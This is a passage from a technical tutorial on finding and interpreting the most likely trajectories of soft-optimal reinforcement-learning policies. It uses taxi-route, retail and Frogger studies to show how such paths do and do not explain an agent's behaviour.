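All trajectories from the same start share the same V(s₀), and α is positive, so a trajectory with a higher return has a higher probability. The k most likely trajectories are therefore the k with the highest returns, and the ranking is the same at every temperature for which the soft values are finite.

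Ziebart and colleagues stated in an early abstract on their method that the most likely trajectory is the one with the lowest cost. Levine treats this as a design goal and looks for a probabilistic model whose most probable trajectory is the one an optimal policy would follow.

A hard planner would therefore find the same path, so an analyst who wants only the path can skip the soft values and run a shortest-path algorithm on the costs. The soft model adds the path's probability, a list of competing paths and the odds between them. In the example, the path through A is e^(1/α) times as likely as each path through B, which is 55 times at α = 0.25 and 1.1 times at α = 10.

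The result can fail if the policy isn't exactly soft-optimal. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. A softmax over hard values gives the separate path a probability of 50% and each of the other two 25%. If we raise the return of each of those two by 0.5, the separate path still has a probability of 38% at α = 1, against 31% for each of the others, so the worst path is the most likely.

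On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, this difference was small. The most likely path under a softmax over hard values shared 77.3% of its distance with the driver's route on average, while the lowest-cost path under the same fitted costs shared 77.7%. The maximum-entropy model's most likely path is also its lowest-cost path, and it shared 78.8%.

Discounting can also make a worse path the most likely one. Suppose each corridor from B has a reward of −1.95 instead of −3, so that every path through B is slightly better than the path through A, with or without discounting. At γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the path through A has probability 0.262 and each path through B has probability 0.246. At S, discounting shrinks the bonus for having a choice at B, but a traveller who reaches B is still equally likely to take each of the three corridors.

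The third exception is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a fixed policy that represents the agent's default behaviour. The weight of a trajectory is then its probability under the reference policy times exp(R/α). Suppose that, by habit, a traveller takes the path through A 5% of the time and the first corridor from B 90% of the time. The most likely path runs through A at temperatures below about 0.35, where the costs outweigh the habit, and through the first corridor at higher temperatures.

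### The greedy rollout is a different path

A greedy rollout, which takes the most probable action at every step, can differ from the most likely trajectory, though people often use it as a substitute because it is quick to compute. In the four-path example, the two differ when the temperature exceeds about 0.91, and the greedy rollout then has a return of −5 instead of the most likely trajectory's −4.

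| Temperature | Most likely trajectory | Its probability | Greedy rollout | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | through A | 0.948 | through A | 0.948 |
| 0.5 | through A | 0.711 | through A | 0.711 |
| 1 | through A | 0.475 | through B | 0.175 |
| 2 | through A | 0.355 | through B | 0.215 |
| 10 | through A | 0.269 | through B | 0.244 |

The probability of a greedy rollout limits how much return it can lose. If the best trajectory has return R* and probability p*, and the rollout has return R_g and probability p_g, then for deterministic, undiscounted problems

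$$R^*-R_g=\alpha(\log p^*-\log p_g)\le-\alpha\log p_g$$

because p* is at most one. At α = 1, a rollout with probability 0.175 can be at most 1.74 worse than the best trajectory, and here it is worse by 1. If a rollout has a probability above one half, no further search is needed, because no other trajectory can be as likely.

### When actions have random results

With random dynamics, the most likely trajectory may contain an action that the agent usually avoids. Suppose an agent takes action X with probability 0.7 and action Y with probability 0.3. X leads to one of ten equally likely end states, while Y always leads to a single end state. Each trajectory through X then has probability 0.07, and the only trajectory through Y has probability 0.3. The most likely trajectory therefore takes Y, even though the agent usually takes X.

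The most likely trajectory also depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. If the modeller merged the ten end states into one, the trajectory through X would have probability 0.7 and would be the most likely.

One alternative is to leave out the transition probabilities and maximise the product of the action probabilities. In the example, this correctly picks X. But it lets the search choose unlikely outcomes without penalty, and it favours outcomes that leave the agent few further decisions. Suppose X leads to a junction 99% of the time, where the agent picks either of two roads with equal probability, and to a ferry the other 1% of the time, with no further choice. The ferry trajectory scores 0.7 and each road trajectory scores 0.35, so the search returns the ferry trajectory even though X rarely leads to the ferry.

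We could instead look for the most probable sequence of actions, summing the probability of each over all the state sequences it could produce. The Viterbi recursion can't do this, because the same actions may lead to different states, in which the policy behaves differently.

Another alternative is to assume that each action always has its most probable outcome, which makes the problem deterministic. This prevents the search from choosing a rare outcome, but it can make a reachable goal unreachable. Suppose pushing a stuck gate opens it 40% of the time and otherwise leaves it shut. The most probable outcome of each push is that the gate stays shut, so under this assumption the traveller never gets through. The Viterbi recursion instead has the gate open at the first push, which has probability 0.4, compared with 0.24 for opening at the second.

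The search also has to use the agent's own distribution. The Viterbi search that Snoswell and colleagues describe instead maximises the probability under the conditioned model. The earlier example offered a choice between a safe return of 0 and a gamble that loses 10 nine times in ten. If the prize for winning rises from 2 to 3, winning the gamble becomes the conditioned model's most likely trajectory at α = 1, with a probability of 67%. A soft-optimal agent would gamble and win only about 0.002% of the time.

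### When the agent can change the odds

The conditioned model is correct for an agent that really can change the odds and pays for doing so. Todorov (2011), in *Finding the Most Likely Trajectories of Optimally-Controlled Stochastic Systems*, studies controllers of this kind. Left alone, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′|s), which he calls the passive dynamics. The controller can replace these probabilities with any others, as long as it doesn't make an impossible transition possible. At each step it pays a cost q(s) for the state it is in, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones. With values in reward units and α = 1, the optimal probabilities are

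$$u^*(s'\mid s)=p(s'\mid s)\,\exp\big(-q(s)+V(s')-V(s)\big)$$

Multiplying these along a trajectory makes the intermediate values cancel, as they do for a soft-optimal policy with deterministic dynamics. What remains is

$$-\log p(\tau)=\text{final cost}+\sum_t\big[q(s_t)-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\big]+V(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for every trajectory from the same start, so it doesn't affect the search. The most likely trajectory of the random system is therefore the lowest-cost trajectory of a deterministic problem with step cost q(s) − log p(s′|s). Solving that problem doesn't require the value function, which is a great advantage for systems with many dimensions, where computing it everywhere is infeasible.

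The theorem covers fixed-horizon problems and allows q to be any function of the state. However, it requires the controller to set the next-state probabilities directly, subject to a Kullback–Leibler penalty. This restriction excludes, for example, a gambler who can't influence the outcome of a bet.

In continuous time, Todorov's result also requires the controls to act in the same directions as the noise, with a quadratic cost matched to the size of the noise. The noise must affect every direction and be equally strong in every state, and the best trajectory must be smooth. He also has to redefine "most likely", because any exact path has probability zero. He compares two smooth paths by taking the ratio of the probabilities that the system stays inside a thin tube around each, in the limit as the tubes shrink. The deterministic problem then has an extra cost equal to half the divergence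 of the passive drift. This cost is positive where the system's own motion amplifies small disturbances.

His numerical example shows why the extra cost term matters. A point on a line starts at 0, an unstable equilibrium between two stable ones. The controller is penalized for pushing the point and for letting it finish away from 0. Without noise, the best plan is to do nothing, since the point stays balanced. With a noise level of 0.6, the controlled system is most often near 0. When the noise doubles, staying balanced becomes hard and control is penalized less, so the system tends to drift away and return near the end. The deterministic problem reproduces this change, whereas a planner that ignored the noise would do nothing in both cases.

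Todorov's numerical method searches from an initial guess, and different guesses led to two kinds of solution, so a single run may return a path that is only locally the most likely. He also points out that the most likely trajectory needn't pass through the most likely state at each moment. In the four-path example at α = 1, it misses B.

### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, a policy gives a probability density, which is probability per unit of length or volume. The peak of a density depends on the coordinates we use to describe the actions, because changing coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others.

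"The most likely action" has a definite meaning only once the coordinates are chosen, because the density of the same policy can peak at different actions in different coordinates. Soft actor-critic, for example, samples u from a Gaussian and squashes it into an action a = tanh(u). If the Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density of u peaks at 0, which corresponds to a = 0. But the density of a dips at 0 and peaks near −0.96 and 0.96, because the squashing crowds large positive and negative values of u together near the ends of the range.

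The density of a whole trajectory also depends on the units used for actions, and this is a bigger problem when comparing trajectories of different lengths. Measuring a one-dimensional action in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 for every step. If one trajectory has two more steps than another, its density therefore falls by an extra factor of 10,000, although the behaviour is the same.

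For an exact soft-optimal policy with deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the action sequence with the highest return also has the highest density among sequences of the same length, provided we use the coordinates in which we defined the entropy bonus. The return doesn't depend on the coordinates, so it is safer to present this trajectory as the one with the highest return than as the most likely one. Todorov's tubes avoid the problem differently, by using a measure of distance relative to the noise that doesn't depend on the coordinates.

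### Learned policies

If a neural network represents the policy, there may be too many states for Viterbi or Dijkstra to visit. The simplest substitute is to draw many trajectories from the policy, compute the probability of each, and keep the most likely. If the most likely trajectory has probability p, then N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so finding it 95% of the time takes about 3/p draws. At α = 1, five draws miss the path through A 4% of the time. But a 50-step trajectory in which every action has probability 0.9 has probability 0.005, even with deterministic dynamics, so finding it 95% of the time takes about 580 draws.

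Sharpening the action probabilities, for example by squaring them and rescaling them to add to one, can slow this search rather than speed it up. In the four-path example at α = 1, it makes the best path harder to find because it lowers the probability of going to A from 0.475 to 0.450. Recomputing the policy at half the temperature would raise that probability to 0.711. Sharpening each choice separately moves the policy towards the greedy rollout, whereas lowering the temperature in the soft Bellman equation also reduces how much the extra corridors add to B's value.

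Beam search, a more systematic method, keeps a fixed number of partial trajectories (the beam width), extends each by every possible action, and discards all but the most probable results. With a width of one, it is the greedy rollout. With a width of two, it keeps both A and B after the first step and finds the path through A. But if S led to A and to ten junctions like B, each with three corridors, a beam of width ten would keep the ten junctions and discard A, even though the path through A would still be 2.7 times as likely as any other.

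We can often tell whether a beam search has made this mistake by recording the highest probability among the partial trajectories it discards. Extending a partial trajectory never raises its probability, so if the best complete trajectory found is at least as probable as the recorded value, no other trajectory is more likely. In the four-path example, a beam of width one discards A at 0.475 and ends with a path of probability 0.175, so the check correctly does not guarantee that this path is the most likely.

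Even a perfect search may not find the trajectory with the highest return, because it finds the most likely trajectory under the learned policy, and small errors in the network's values add up over many steps. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, and a sampled trajectory has a higher return than the search result. If the sampled trajectory is more probable under the network's action probabilities, the search missed it. If it is less probable, the network's policy isn't exactly soft-optimal.

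## Using the most likely trajectory to explain behaviour

Suppose a program displays the path through A and labels it the traveller's most likely trajectory. A viewer may want to know what the traveller will probably do, why the traveller would choose A over B, or what the traveller is trying to achieve. The path alone isn't enough to answer any of these questions, and each requires different extra information.

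### Prediction, reasons and purpose

Predicting behaviour requires probabilities. At α = 1, the path through A is the most likely trajectory, but the traveller takes a different path 52.5% of the time. Someone who wants to meet the traveller on the way would have a slightly better chance at B than at A, but would need the visit probabilities to know this.

To explain a choice, we need an alternative to compare it with. "Why does the traveller go through A?" usually means "Why through A and not through B?", and someone who had expected the traveller to stay at home would need a different answer. To compare A with B, we have to find the traveller's best trajectory through B and its total reward.

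To infer a traveller's goal or rewards from a path, we need rival hypotheses about them. A path is evidence for a goal only if it would be less likely under the other goals.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes three similar tasks that use the same model of taxi drivers' preferences: predicting a driver's decision at the next junction, predicting the route to a known destination, and inferring the destination of a driver who has completed part of a route. Only the second task has a path as its answer.

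### Comparing the path with an alternative

The following procedure is for "why this and not that?" questions.

1. Find the most likely trajectory, τ*, and show it with its probability.
2. Ask the user what they expected instead, and turn the answer into a condition such as "passes through B" or "avoids the motorway".
3. Find the most likely trajectory that meets the condition, τ′.
4. Report the log odds between τ* and τ′.
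5. Divide the difference in return among the terms of the reward function.
6. Report the total probability of all trajectories that meet the condition.

Step 3 can use the search for τ* with only small changes. If the user asks about avoiding a road, the search runs again without that road. If the user asks about passing through B, the result is the most likely path from the start to B followed by the most likely path from B to the goal. Some conditions need a larger state. For "visits the bank and the post office, in either order", the state must also record which of the two the traveller has already visited, so there are up to four times as many states.

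With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the log odds in step 4 are the difference in return divided by α. In the four-path example this difference is 1, so the odds of the path through A against the best path through B are 2.7 to 1 at α = 1 and 55 to 1 at α = 0.25. The first looks like a mild preference and the second like near-certainty, although the returns are the same, so an explanation should give the difference in return as well as the odds. If the analyst fitted the temperature to data, the odds also need an error range. In the earlier case where 80 of 100 travellers went through A, the fitted odds are 12 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 20.

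Step 6 is there because the odds between two single paths can be misleading about the choice the user asked about. Let V_C(s₀) be the soft value of the start when the agent may only use trajectories that meet the condition. Since exp(V/α) is the total weight of the available trajectories,

$$P(\text{condition})=\exp\Big(\frac{V_C(s_0)-V(s_0)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

At α = 1, deleting B changes the soft value of the start from −3.26 to −4. The probability of avoiding B is therefore exp(−0.744) = 0.475, so the traveller goes through B 52.5% of the time. A user who asks why the traveller prefers A to B should hear that the traveller goes to B slightly more often at this temperature. At α = 0.25, the traveller goes through A 94.8% of the time, so the question's premise is correct.

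When actions have random results, the log odds of two trajectories no longer equal their difference in return divided by α, and it helps to report the agent's choices separately from chance. Take the earlier gamble, which returns +2 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, against a safe return of 0. At α = 1, the log odds of playing safe against gambling and winning are 11.1, of which 8.8 comes from the agent's preference for the safe action and 2.3 from the small chance of winning. The difference in return is −2, so the deterministic formula would make winning the gamble 7.4 times as likely as playing safe, when playing safe is actually about 66,000 times as likely.

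### Which rewards made the difference

A reward function is often a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of travel and money spent on tolls. If w_k is the weight of feature k and F_k(τ) is the total of that feature along a trajectory, then

$$R(\tau^*)-R(\tau')=\sum_k w_k\big[F_k(\tau^*)-F_k(\tau')\big]$$

Dividing each term by α gives that feature's contribution to the log odds.

Suppose the costs in the four-path example consist of minutes and tolls, and the traveller minds a toll of 1 as much as a minute:

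| Path | Minutes | Tolls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Through B, first corridor | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Through B, second corridor | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Through B, third corridor | 3 | 2 | −5 |

The path through A is two minutes faster than the first corridor but costs 1 more in tolls. At α = 1, the time saved adds 2 to the log odds of taking the path through A, and the toll subtracts 1. The time saving alone would make this path 7.4 times as likely as the first corridor, and the toll reduces that to 2.7 times.

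However, all three corridors are equally good answers to "what if the traveller had gone through B?". Going through A takes one minute less than the second corridor and costs the same in tolls. It takes the same time as the third and costs 1 less in tolls. Both comparisons are correct, but they give different reasons for going through A. A program that shows only one of them picks the reason arbitrarily, so it should show all the tied alternatives or ask the user which corridor they had in mind.

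Everyday units make such comparisons easier to follow. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) criticises an earlier system that explained actions by how often they led to high-reward states, partly because people without technical training may find utility hard to understand. An explanation such as "two minutes faster, but with a toll" avoids this problem. Ziebart and colleagues converted the costs they fitted to Pittsburgh taxi drivers into seconds. These costs include a fixed 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which penalises routes with many short roads. With 50 fewer segments, a route's cost is 70 seconds lower from that term alone.

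The breakdown requires more knowledge of the rewards than the odds do. If the toll roads in the data are nearly always the fast ones, an analyst who infers the weights from behaviour may know the total difference between two routes fairly well but be unable to divide it between time and tolls. Dividing the difference among the steps of a route is harder still, because many reward functions that distribute reward differently across the steps produce exactly the same behaviour. The procedure also gives precise odds and a precise breakdown when the reward function is wrong, so the analyst has to check the reward function against behaviour separately.

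Sometimes the user asks about an actual trip, such as one through the second corridor. Step 3 is then unnecessary, because the analyst can compare the observed trip directly with any other. If the user asks why the traveller took the second corridor instead of the first, the model cannot explain the choice, because the odds are 1 to 1. Either the choice was random or the traveller cares about something that the reward function leaves out.

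### How well likely paths match real routes

For each of the 7,403 test trips in their Pittsburgh study, Ziebart and colleagues predicted a path from the start and destination alone and compared it with the path the driver took. They measured the average share of the distance the two paths had in common and the percentage of trips in which this share was at least 90%. They also measured the average log probability of the drivers' paths, but their text and table caption are inconsistent about whether these paths came from the training trips or the test trips.

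| Model | Average distance shared | Trips sharing at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Softmax over hard values, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over hard values, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, searches for costs that make the observed routes clearly better than any alternative. The maximum-entropy model did best on all three measures, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant at the 1% level.

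The maximum-entropy model's most likely path is its lowest-cost path, so the distance measures test the fitted costs more than the entropy bonus. The model's advantage over the fastest route is 6.4 percentage points, and costs fitted with a softmax over hard values already give an advantage of 5.4 points. The results are therefore good evidence that taxi drivers care about more than estimated travel time, which supports using the fitted costs to explain their routes. They are much weaker evidence that drivers randomise as a soft-optimal policy does.

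Log probability tests the whole distribution. The difference of 1.06 means that, on a typical trip, the maximum-entropy model gave the driver's path about 2.9 times the probability that the softmax over hard values did. But a log probability of −6.85 is still a probability of only about 0.1%. The model can give the driver's exact route this little probability even when the predicted path shares most of its distance with that route. A map of visit probabilities, with the most likely path drawn on top, is therefore more useful than the path alone for predicting where the driver will go.

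Two choices by Ziebart and colleagues made the task easier. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips for being too short, too noisy or looping too much. They also fitted the model within a limited class of reasonably good paths, which excludes many long detours that would otherwise receive some of the probability.

Shoppers have less reason to hurry than taxi drivers, and a single best path describes their movements less well. Lee, Barde and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Customer Trajectories with Reinforcement Learning for Practical Retail Insights*, cite earlier research in which shoppers' routes deviated from the shortest path by 28% on average. Their own data include 3,054 usable trips recorded by overhead cameras in one convenience store. They trained an agent with PPO and an entropy bonus to collect a given basket of products and go to a given checkout. They compared heatmaps of where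 simulated and real shoppers went using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Source of the simulated routes | Divergence from real shoppers, averaged over baskets |
|---|---|
| Shortest route through all the products | 0.777 |
| Random order of products, favouring nearby ones | 0.676 |
| Maximum-entropy agent | 0.476 |

For trips to buy cold food, the shortest route ran through the upper half of the store, but some real shoppers went through the lower half. Of the three methods, only the agent reproduced this longer route. An explanation that showed only the shortest route would have left out the shoppers who took the longer one.

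Lee and colleagues tested samples from a distribution, so their results don't support showing the agent's most likely trajectory, which would probably be a bad explanation. The agent gets its reward at the checkout, mainly for having the right products, without discounting. An exact soft-optimal policy would make all trips with the same reward equally likely, however direct or roundabout. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting many different places once it has met its main objectives, so unless it has a target trip length, its highest-return trajectory would wander through as much of the store as the time limit allows. The bonus also makes it hard to know how much of the improvement came from entropy.

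The simulated routes were nonetheless useful for planning. Lee and colleagues used each method to choose a product that customers buy on impulse and a new place for it, then replayed real customers' routes through the changed store. The agent's choice gave an estimated profit of 16 cents per customer, the same as a choice based on real routes, whereas the other two methods gave 9 and 5 cents. They tested only one group of customers and moved only one product. Some of the estimates behind the test were also rough. For soft drinks, the estimated probability of an impulse purchase was 7.2 from the simulated routes and 3.2 from the real ones, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

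### Showing people likely paths from trained agents

Likely paths can also help people understand artificial agents, and researchers can compare what people conclude from a path with how the agent performs. Sequeira and Gervasio built a system that looks for likely sequences of actions leading out of difficult situations. It estimates the policy and the dynamics by counting how often the agent took each action in each state and where the action led. It then picks a starting state whose value is no higher than that of any state that can follow it, and uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm to find the most likely path to each of several high-value states. Finally, it selects the path with the largest product of probability and the value of its final state, and turns that path into a short video clip.

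Because of this last step, the clip may not show the most likely of these paths. A path with probability 0.2 to a state worth 100 scores higher than one with probability 0.5 to a state worth 30. The rule also works only when the values are positive. If the final states had negative values, as they would if every reward were negative, a less likely path to the same state would score higher.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the clips with agents that played a version of Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. They gave two of the agents deliberate handicaps. The "high-vision" agent noticed cars from too far away, and the "fear-water" agent received a huge penalty for dying in the river. Over 2,000 test games, the agents lost their lives in very different ways:

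| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

In an online study, people watched clips of the agents and judged their abilities. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a short sequence of an agent overcoming a difficulty and reaching its goal can give an accurate picture of its strategy. But people who saw only good moments or only bad ones could form wrong expectations of the agent's performance. Clips of frequent and infrequent situations gave a better idea of its general ability.

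The table suggests why a likely path isn't enough to judge an agent's ability. The high-vision agent lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves, but the search conditions on ending in a high-value state, so the path it returns can't include such a failure. The user should therefore also see how often the agent reaches such a state. Sequeira and Gervasio describe their clips as aids to interpretation, not as explanations.

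These paths also differ from the most likely trajectories of a soft-optimal policy, because the agents learned ordinary Q-values and explored with a softmax over them. Estimating the policy from counts can mix in the agent's past exploration, so a path may include behaviour that the agent has since dropped. Each agent observed only what lay in the four directions around the frog, so different positions in the game can look identical to it. A path through the observed states may therefore join steps that could never follow one another in a real game.

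Sequeira and Gervasio also review systems that choose what to show in other ways. One by van der Waa and colleagues, which is close to the procedure above, takes a question of the form "why this and not that?", builds a path from the most likely states and actions, and puts the result into a sentence template. Amir and Amir instead select moments where the Q-values of the available actions differ most. In their test with three agents trained for different lengths of time, these moments helped people judge which agent was better. A large difference in Q-values means that the choice matters, but seeing where the choice leads requires a path rather than a single moment.

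### When an unlikely path is a better explanation

If the user wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve, the best trajectory to show may not be a likely one. Following work by Anca Dragan and colleagues, roboticists distinguish between predictable and legible motion. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it. When a robot reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, moving its hand straight to the cup is predictable, but swinging it out away from the other cup is more legible.

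People make a similar adjustment when they teach. In two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016), people demonstrating a task behaved differently from people just doing it, in ways that made the task's rewards easier to infer.

Sequeira and Gervasio describe two methods for choosing informative examples of an agent's trajectories. Huang and colleagues model how a person infers an agent's rewards from examples, then pick the examples that make the correct inference most probable. Lage and colleagues pick the trajectories from which an observer could best reconstruct the policy. They model the observer as either using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning or imitating the agent directly. Their tests with people showed that the right model of the observer depends on the task.

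The trajectory formula shows exactly how an informative path differs from a likely one. Suppose an observer is choosing between the agent's true rewards, which give trajectory τ a return R₁(τ), and a rival set of rewards, which give it R₂(τ). By Bayes' rule, seeing τ adds this amount to the log odds in favour of the true rewards:

$$\frac{R_1(\tau)-R_2(\tau)}{\alpha}-\log\frac{Z_1}{Z_2}$$

Z₁ and Z₂ are the partition functions for the two sets of rewards, and neither varies between paths from the same start. The most informative path is therefore the one with the largest R₁ − R₂, whereas the most likely path is the one with the largest R₁.

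In the four-path example with minutes and tolls, suppose the observer wants to know whether the traveller minds tolls. The true traveller minds a toll of 1 as much as a minute, the rival hypothesis is that the traveller cares only about time, and the observer starts out undecided. At α = 1:

| Path | Probability if the traveller minds tolls | Probability if not | Observer's belief that the traveller minds tolls |
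|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 0.475 | 0.399 | 54% |
| First corridor (no toll) | 0.175 | 0.054 | 76% |
| Second corridor | 0.175 | 0.147 | 54% |
| Third corridor | 0.175 | 0.399 | 30% |

Seeing the traveller take the most likely path gives an observer little evidence about whether the traveller cares about tolls, because one who ignored tolls would often take it too. The toll-free route is the most informative, and seeing it once provides as much evidence as nearly seven ordinary trips do on average. However, predicting that the traveller will take the toll-free route would be wrong 82.5% of the time.

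The most likely trajectory can also be the most informative one. In the earlier network with a shop, the most likely trajectory of a traveller heading for the original goal runs through A. Moving to A is also the clearest early sign of that goal, because it raises the observer's belief that this is the goal from 50% to 91%.

How much an observer learns also depends on why they think they are seeing the path. The figure of 76% is right for someone who believes they are watching an ordinary trip. Someone who knows that the program picks the most informative path can be certain that the traveller does not ignore tolls, because the program would otherwise have shown the third corridor. An observer who mistakes the first corridor for the traveller's usual route will expect the wrong path, so the display should state whether the program chose the path because it is likely or because it is informative.

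## Checking that one trajectory represents the behaviour

A search for the most likely trajectory always returns one, even if the agent rarely follows it or doesn't pursue the assumed reward at all. Before presenting the trajectory as an explanation, an analyst should check how probable it is, whether the number of alternative trajectories is meaningful, whether the agent is soft-optimal for the assumed reward, and whether another reward would explain the behaviour equally well.

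### How much probability the path holds

Suppose a route has 50 junctions. At each one, the driver takes the usual road with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a side street that rejoins the route before the next junction. If the choices are independent, the most likely trajectory takes the usual road every time, but its probability is only about 0.5%, as in the earlier 50-step example. A typical trajectory includes five side streets. Any particular trajectory with five side streets is about 59,000 times less likely than the one with none, but there are 2.1 million of them, and together they have a probability of 18%.

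This problem can be detected quickly by comparing the displayed trajectory's −log p(τ) with the path entropy, which is the average of −log p(τ) over the agent's runs. Here the path entropy is 16.3 nats, while the displayed all-usual trajectory has a −log p(τ) of only 5.3 nats, so it is far more probable than a typical run.

The all-usual trajectory has a low probability but still gives a fair picture of a typical run, because the driver takes the usual road at 90% of junctions. This can be checked by drawing about 1,000 runs from the policy and measuring how much of the displayed path each one follows. The spread of these overlaps matters as well as their average. If the driver crosses a river by one bridge in 60% of runs and by another in 40%, the average overlap may look acceptable even though 40% of the runs share almost nothing with the displayed path.

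The remedy is to group trajectories by route or outcome and report each group's probability. If one of the 50 choices is between two bridges and the other 49 are between the main road and a side street, the trajectories over the usual bridge have a total probability of 90%. "The driver takes this bridge 90% of the time, usually by roughly this route" is a much better explanation than a single path with a probability of 0.5%. Counting sampled runs is enough to estimate a group's probability, and with 1,000 runs the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

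Grouping paths can change which one deserves the most attention. In the four-path example at α = 1, grouping by the first move puts the most likely path in the smaller group, so the display should show one path from each group. The groups are best chosen before looking at the results, because a broad enough group can make any path look typical. For example, all four paths belong to the group "reaches the goal", which has a probability of 100%.

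### Whether the number of trajectories means anything

If n identical corridors lead from B, the path through A has probability e/(e + n) at α = 1. The probability is 0.73 with one corridor, 0.48 with three and 0.21 with ten. This drop is reasonable if the corridors are separate roads, because more travellers may then find one that suits them. If they are lanes of the same road, the probability of going through A should not depend on how many lanes the model includes.

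Economists know this as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes a traveller who drives half the time and otherwise takes one of two buses, which differ only in colour. A model fitted to these choices gives the car a probability of 50% and each bus 25%. If the blue bus stops running, the model keeps the odds of car to red bus at two to one, so it predicts that the traveller will drive two thirds of the time. In reality, almost everyone who took the blue bus would switch to the red one.

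Routes that share a road cause a milder version of the problem. In *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020) give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The standard model gives each route a probability of 1/3. They argue that 1/2 for the separate route and 1/4 for each of the others would be more sensible.

An analyst can merge trajectories that look alike, or split one into two copies, and then recompute the probabilities. If the explanation changes, it depends on how the modeller chose to distinguish one trajectory from another.

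Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people's choices depend on the number of similar routes available. One group saw two equally long routes around an obstacle, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. A second group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right. From the first group's choices, the standard model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' own model predicts 47.5%, because it treats the three routes on the right as near-duplicates.

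The result differed significantly from the standard model's prediction but not from the paper's own. However, the groups had only 40 and 37 people, and the test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value against the standard model to about 0.08. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that similar routes compete mainly with each other. It also used a simple grid on a screen, and people preferred one of the three routes on the right for reasons that neither model captures.

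Their correction divides the weight of each trajectory by how crowded its surroundings are:

$$p(\tau)\propto\frac{\exp(R(\tau)/\alpha)}{\sum_{\tau'}s(\tau,\tau')}$$

Here s(τ, τ′) measures how similar two trajectories are in features such as length or distance from an obstacle. If the corridors from B count as identical to each other and completely different from the path through A, the sum is n for each path through B and 1 for the path through A. The extra corridors then cancel, so the path through A keeps a probability of 0.73 for any n.

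To apply the correction, someone has to choose the features and decide how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. The correction also doesn't always make inferences about rewards more reliable. When Bobu and colleagues inferred people's preferences from demonstrations with a robot arm, the result depended on which alternative trajectories they sampled. On one task, with samples of up to 100 trajectories, their model gave more consistent answers than the standard model when both used a single demonstration, but less consistent answers when both used all 12 people's demonstrations together.

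Transport researchers have worked on overlapping routes for much longer. *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) reviews their corrections. Path-size logit, from 1999, adjusts a route's value according to how much it overlaps with others. Nested models group similar options into "nests" and give the choice within each nest its own temperature. Link-nested logit makes every road a nest containing all the routes that use it.

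The nested recursive logit, which Tran and colleagues review, applies this idea in the backward pass by allowing a different temperature at each state. If the temperature is 1 at S and μ at B, with μ between 0 and 1, then V(B) = −3 + μ ln n, and the path through A has probability e/(e + n^μ). Setting μ = 1 gives the ordinary soft-optimal policy. In the limit as μ approaches 0, the corridors count as perfect duplicates.

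| Corridors from B | Ordinary soft-optimal policy | Nested, μ = 0.5 | Perfect duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Knies and colleagues propose a simpler correction that subtracts κ log n from the value of any state with n exits. In the four-path example, κ = 1 cancels the bonus for the three corridors. But the penalty counts every exit, including bad ones. If one of the three corridors had a reward of −10 instead of −3, almost nobody would use it, yet closing it would lower the probability of the path through A from 0.80 to 0.73. Knies and colleagues consider such effects realistic, because people may dislike having too many options. They fitted the model to GPS data and report evidence of this dislike. But the penalty also corrects for overlapping routes, so a positive κ could come from the overlap alone.

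Generative flow networks, which build objects such as molecules step by step, correct for the soft-optimal policy's bias towards objects that it can build in many ways. Deleu describes how to remove this bias by adding α log P_B(s|s′) to the reward for each step from s to s′. P_B is any rule for taking the object apart, and it gives the probability that the state before s′ was s. For each object x, the probabilities of all the ways to take it apart add to one, so the total weight of the trajectories that build x is

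$$\exp(R(x)/\alpha)\sum_{\tau\to x}\prod_t P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1})=\exp(R(x)/\alpha)$$

The probability of each molecule then depends only on its reward. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) credits this correction to Tiapkin and colleagues and extends it to problems that also have rewards along the way. To apply the correction to the traveller, we would have to treat reaching the goal through A and through B as different endings.

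These corrections are for describing people, or agents trained with one of the corrections. They should not be used to describe an agent that follows the ordinary soft-optimal policy. For example, an agent trained with an entropy bonus and given ten equivalent actions at B goes to B 79% of the time, and an explanation of its behaviour should include that figure.

### Whether the agent is soft-optimal for the assumed reward

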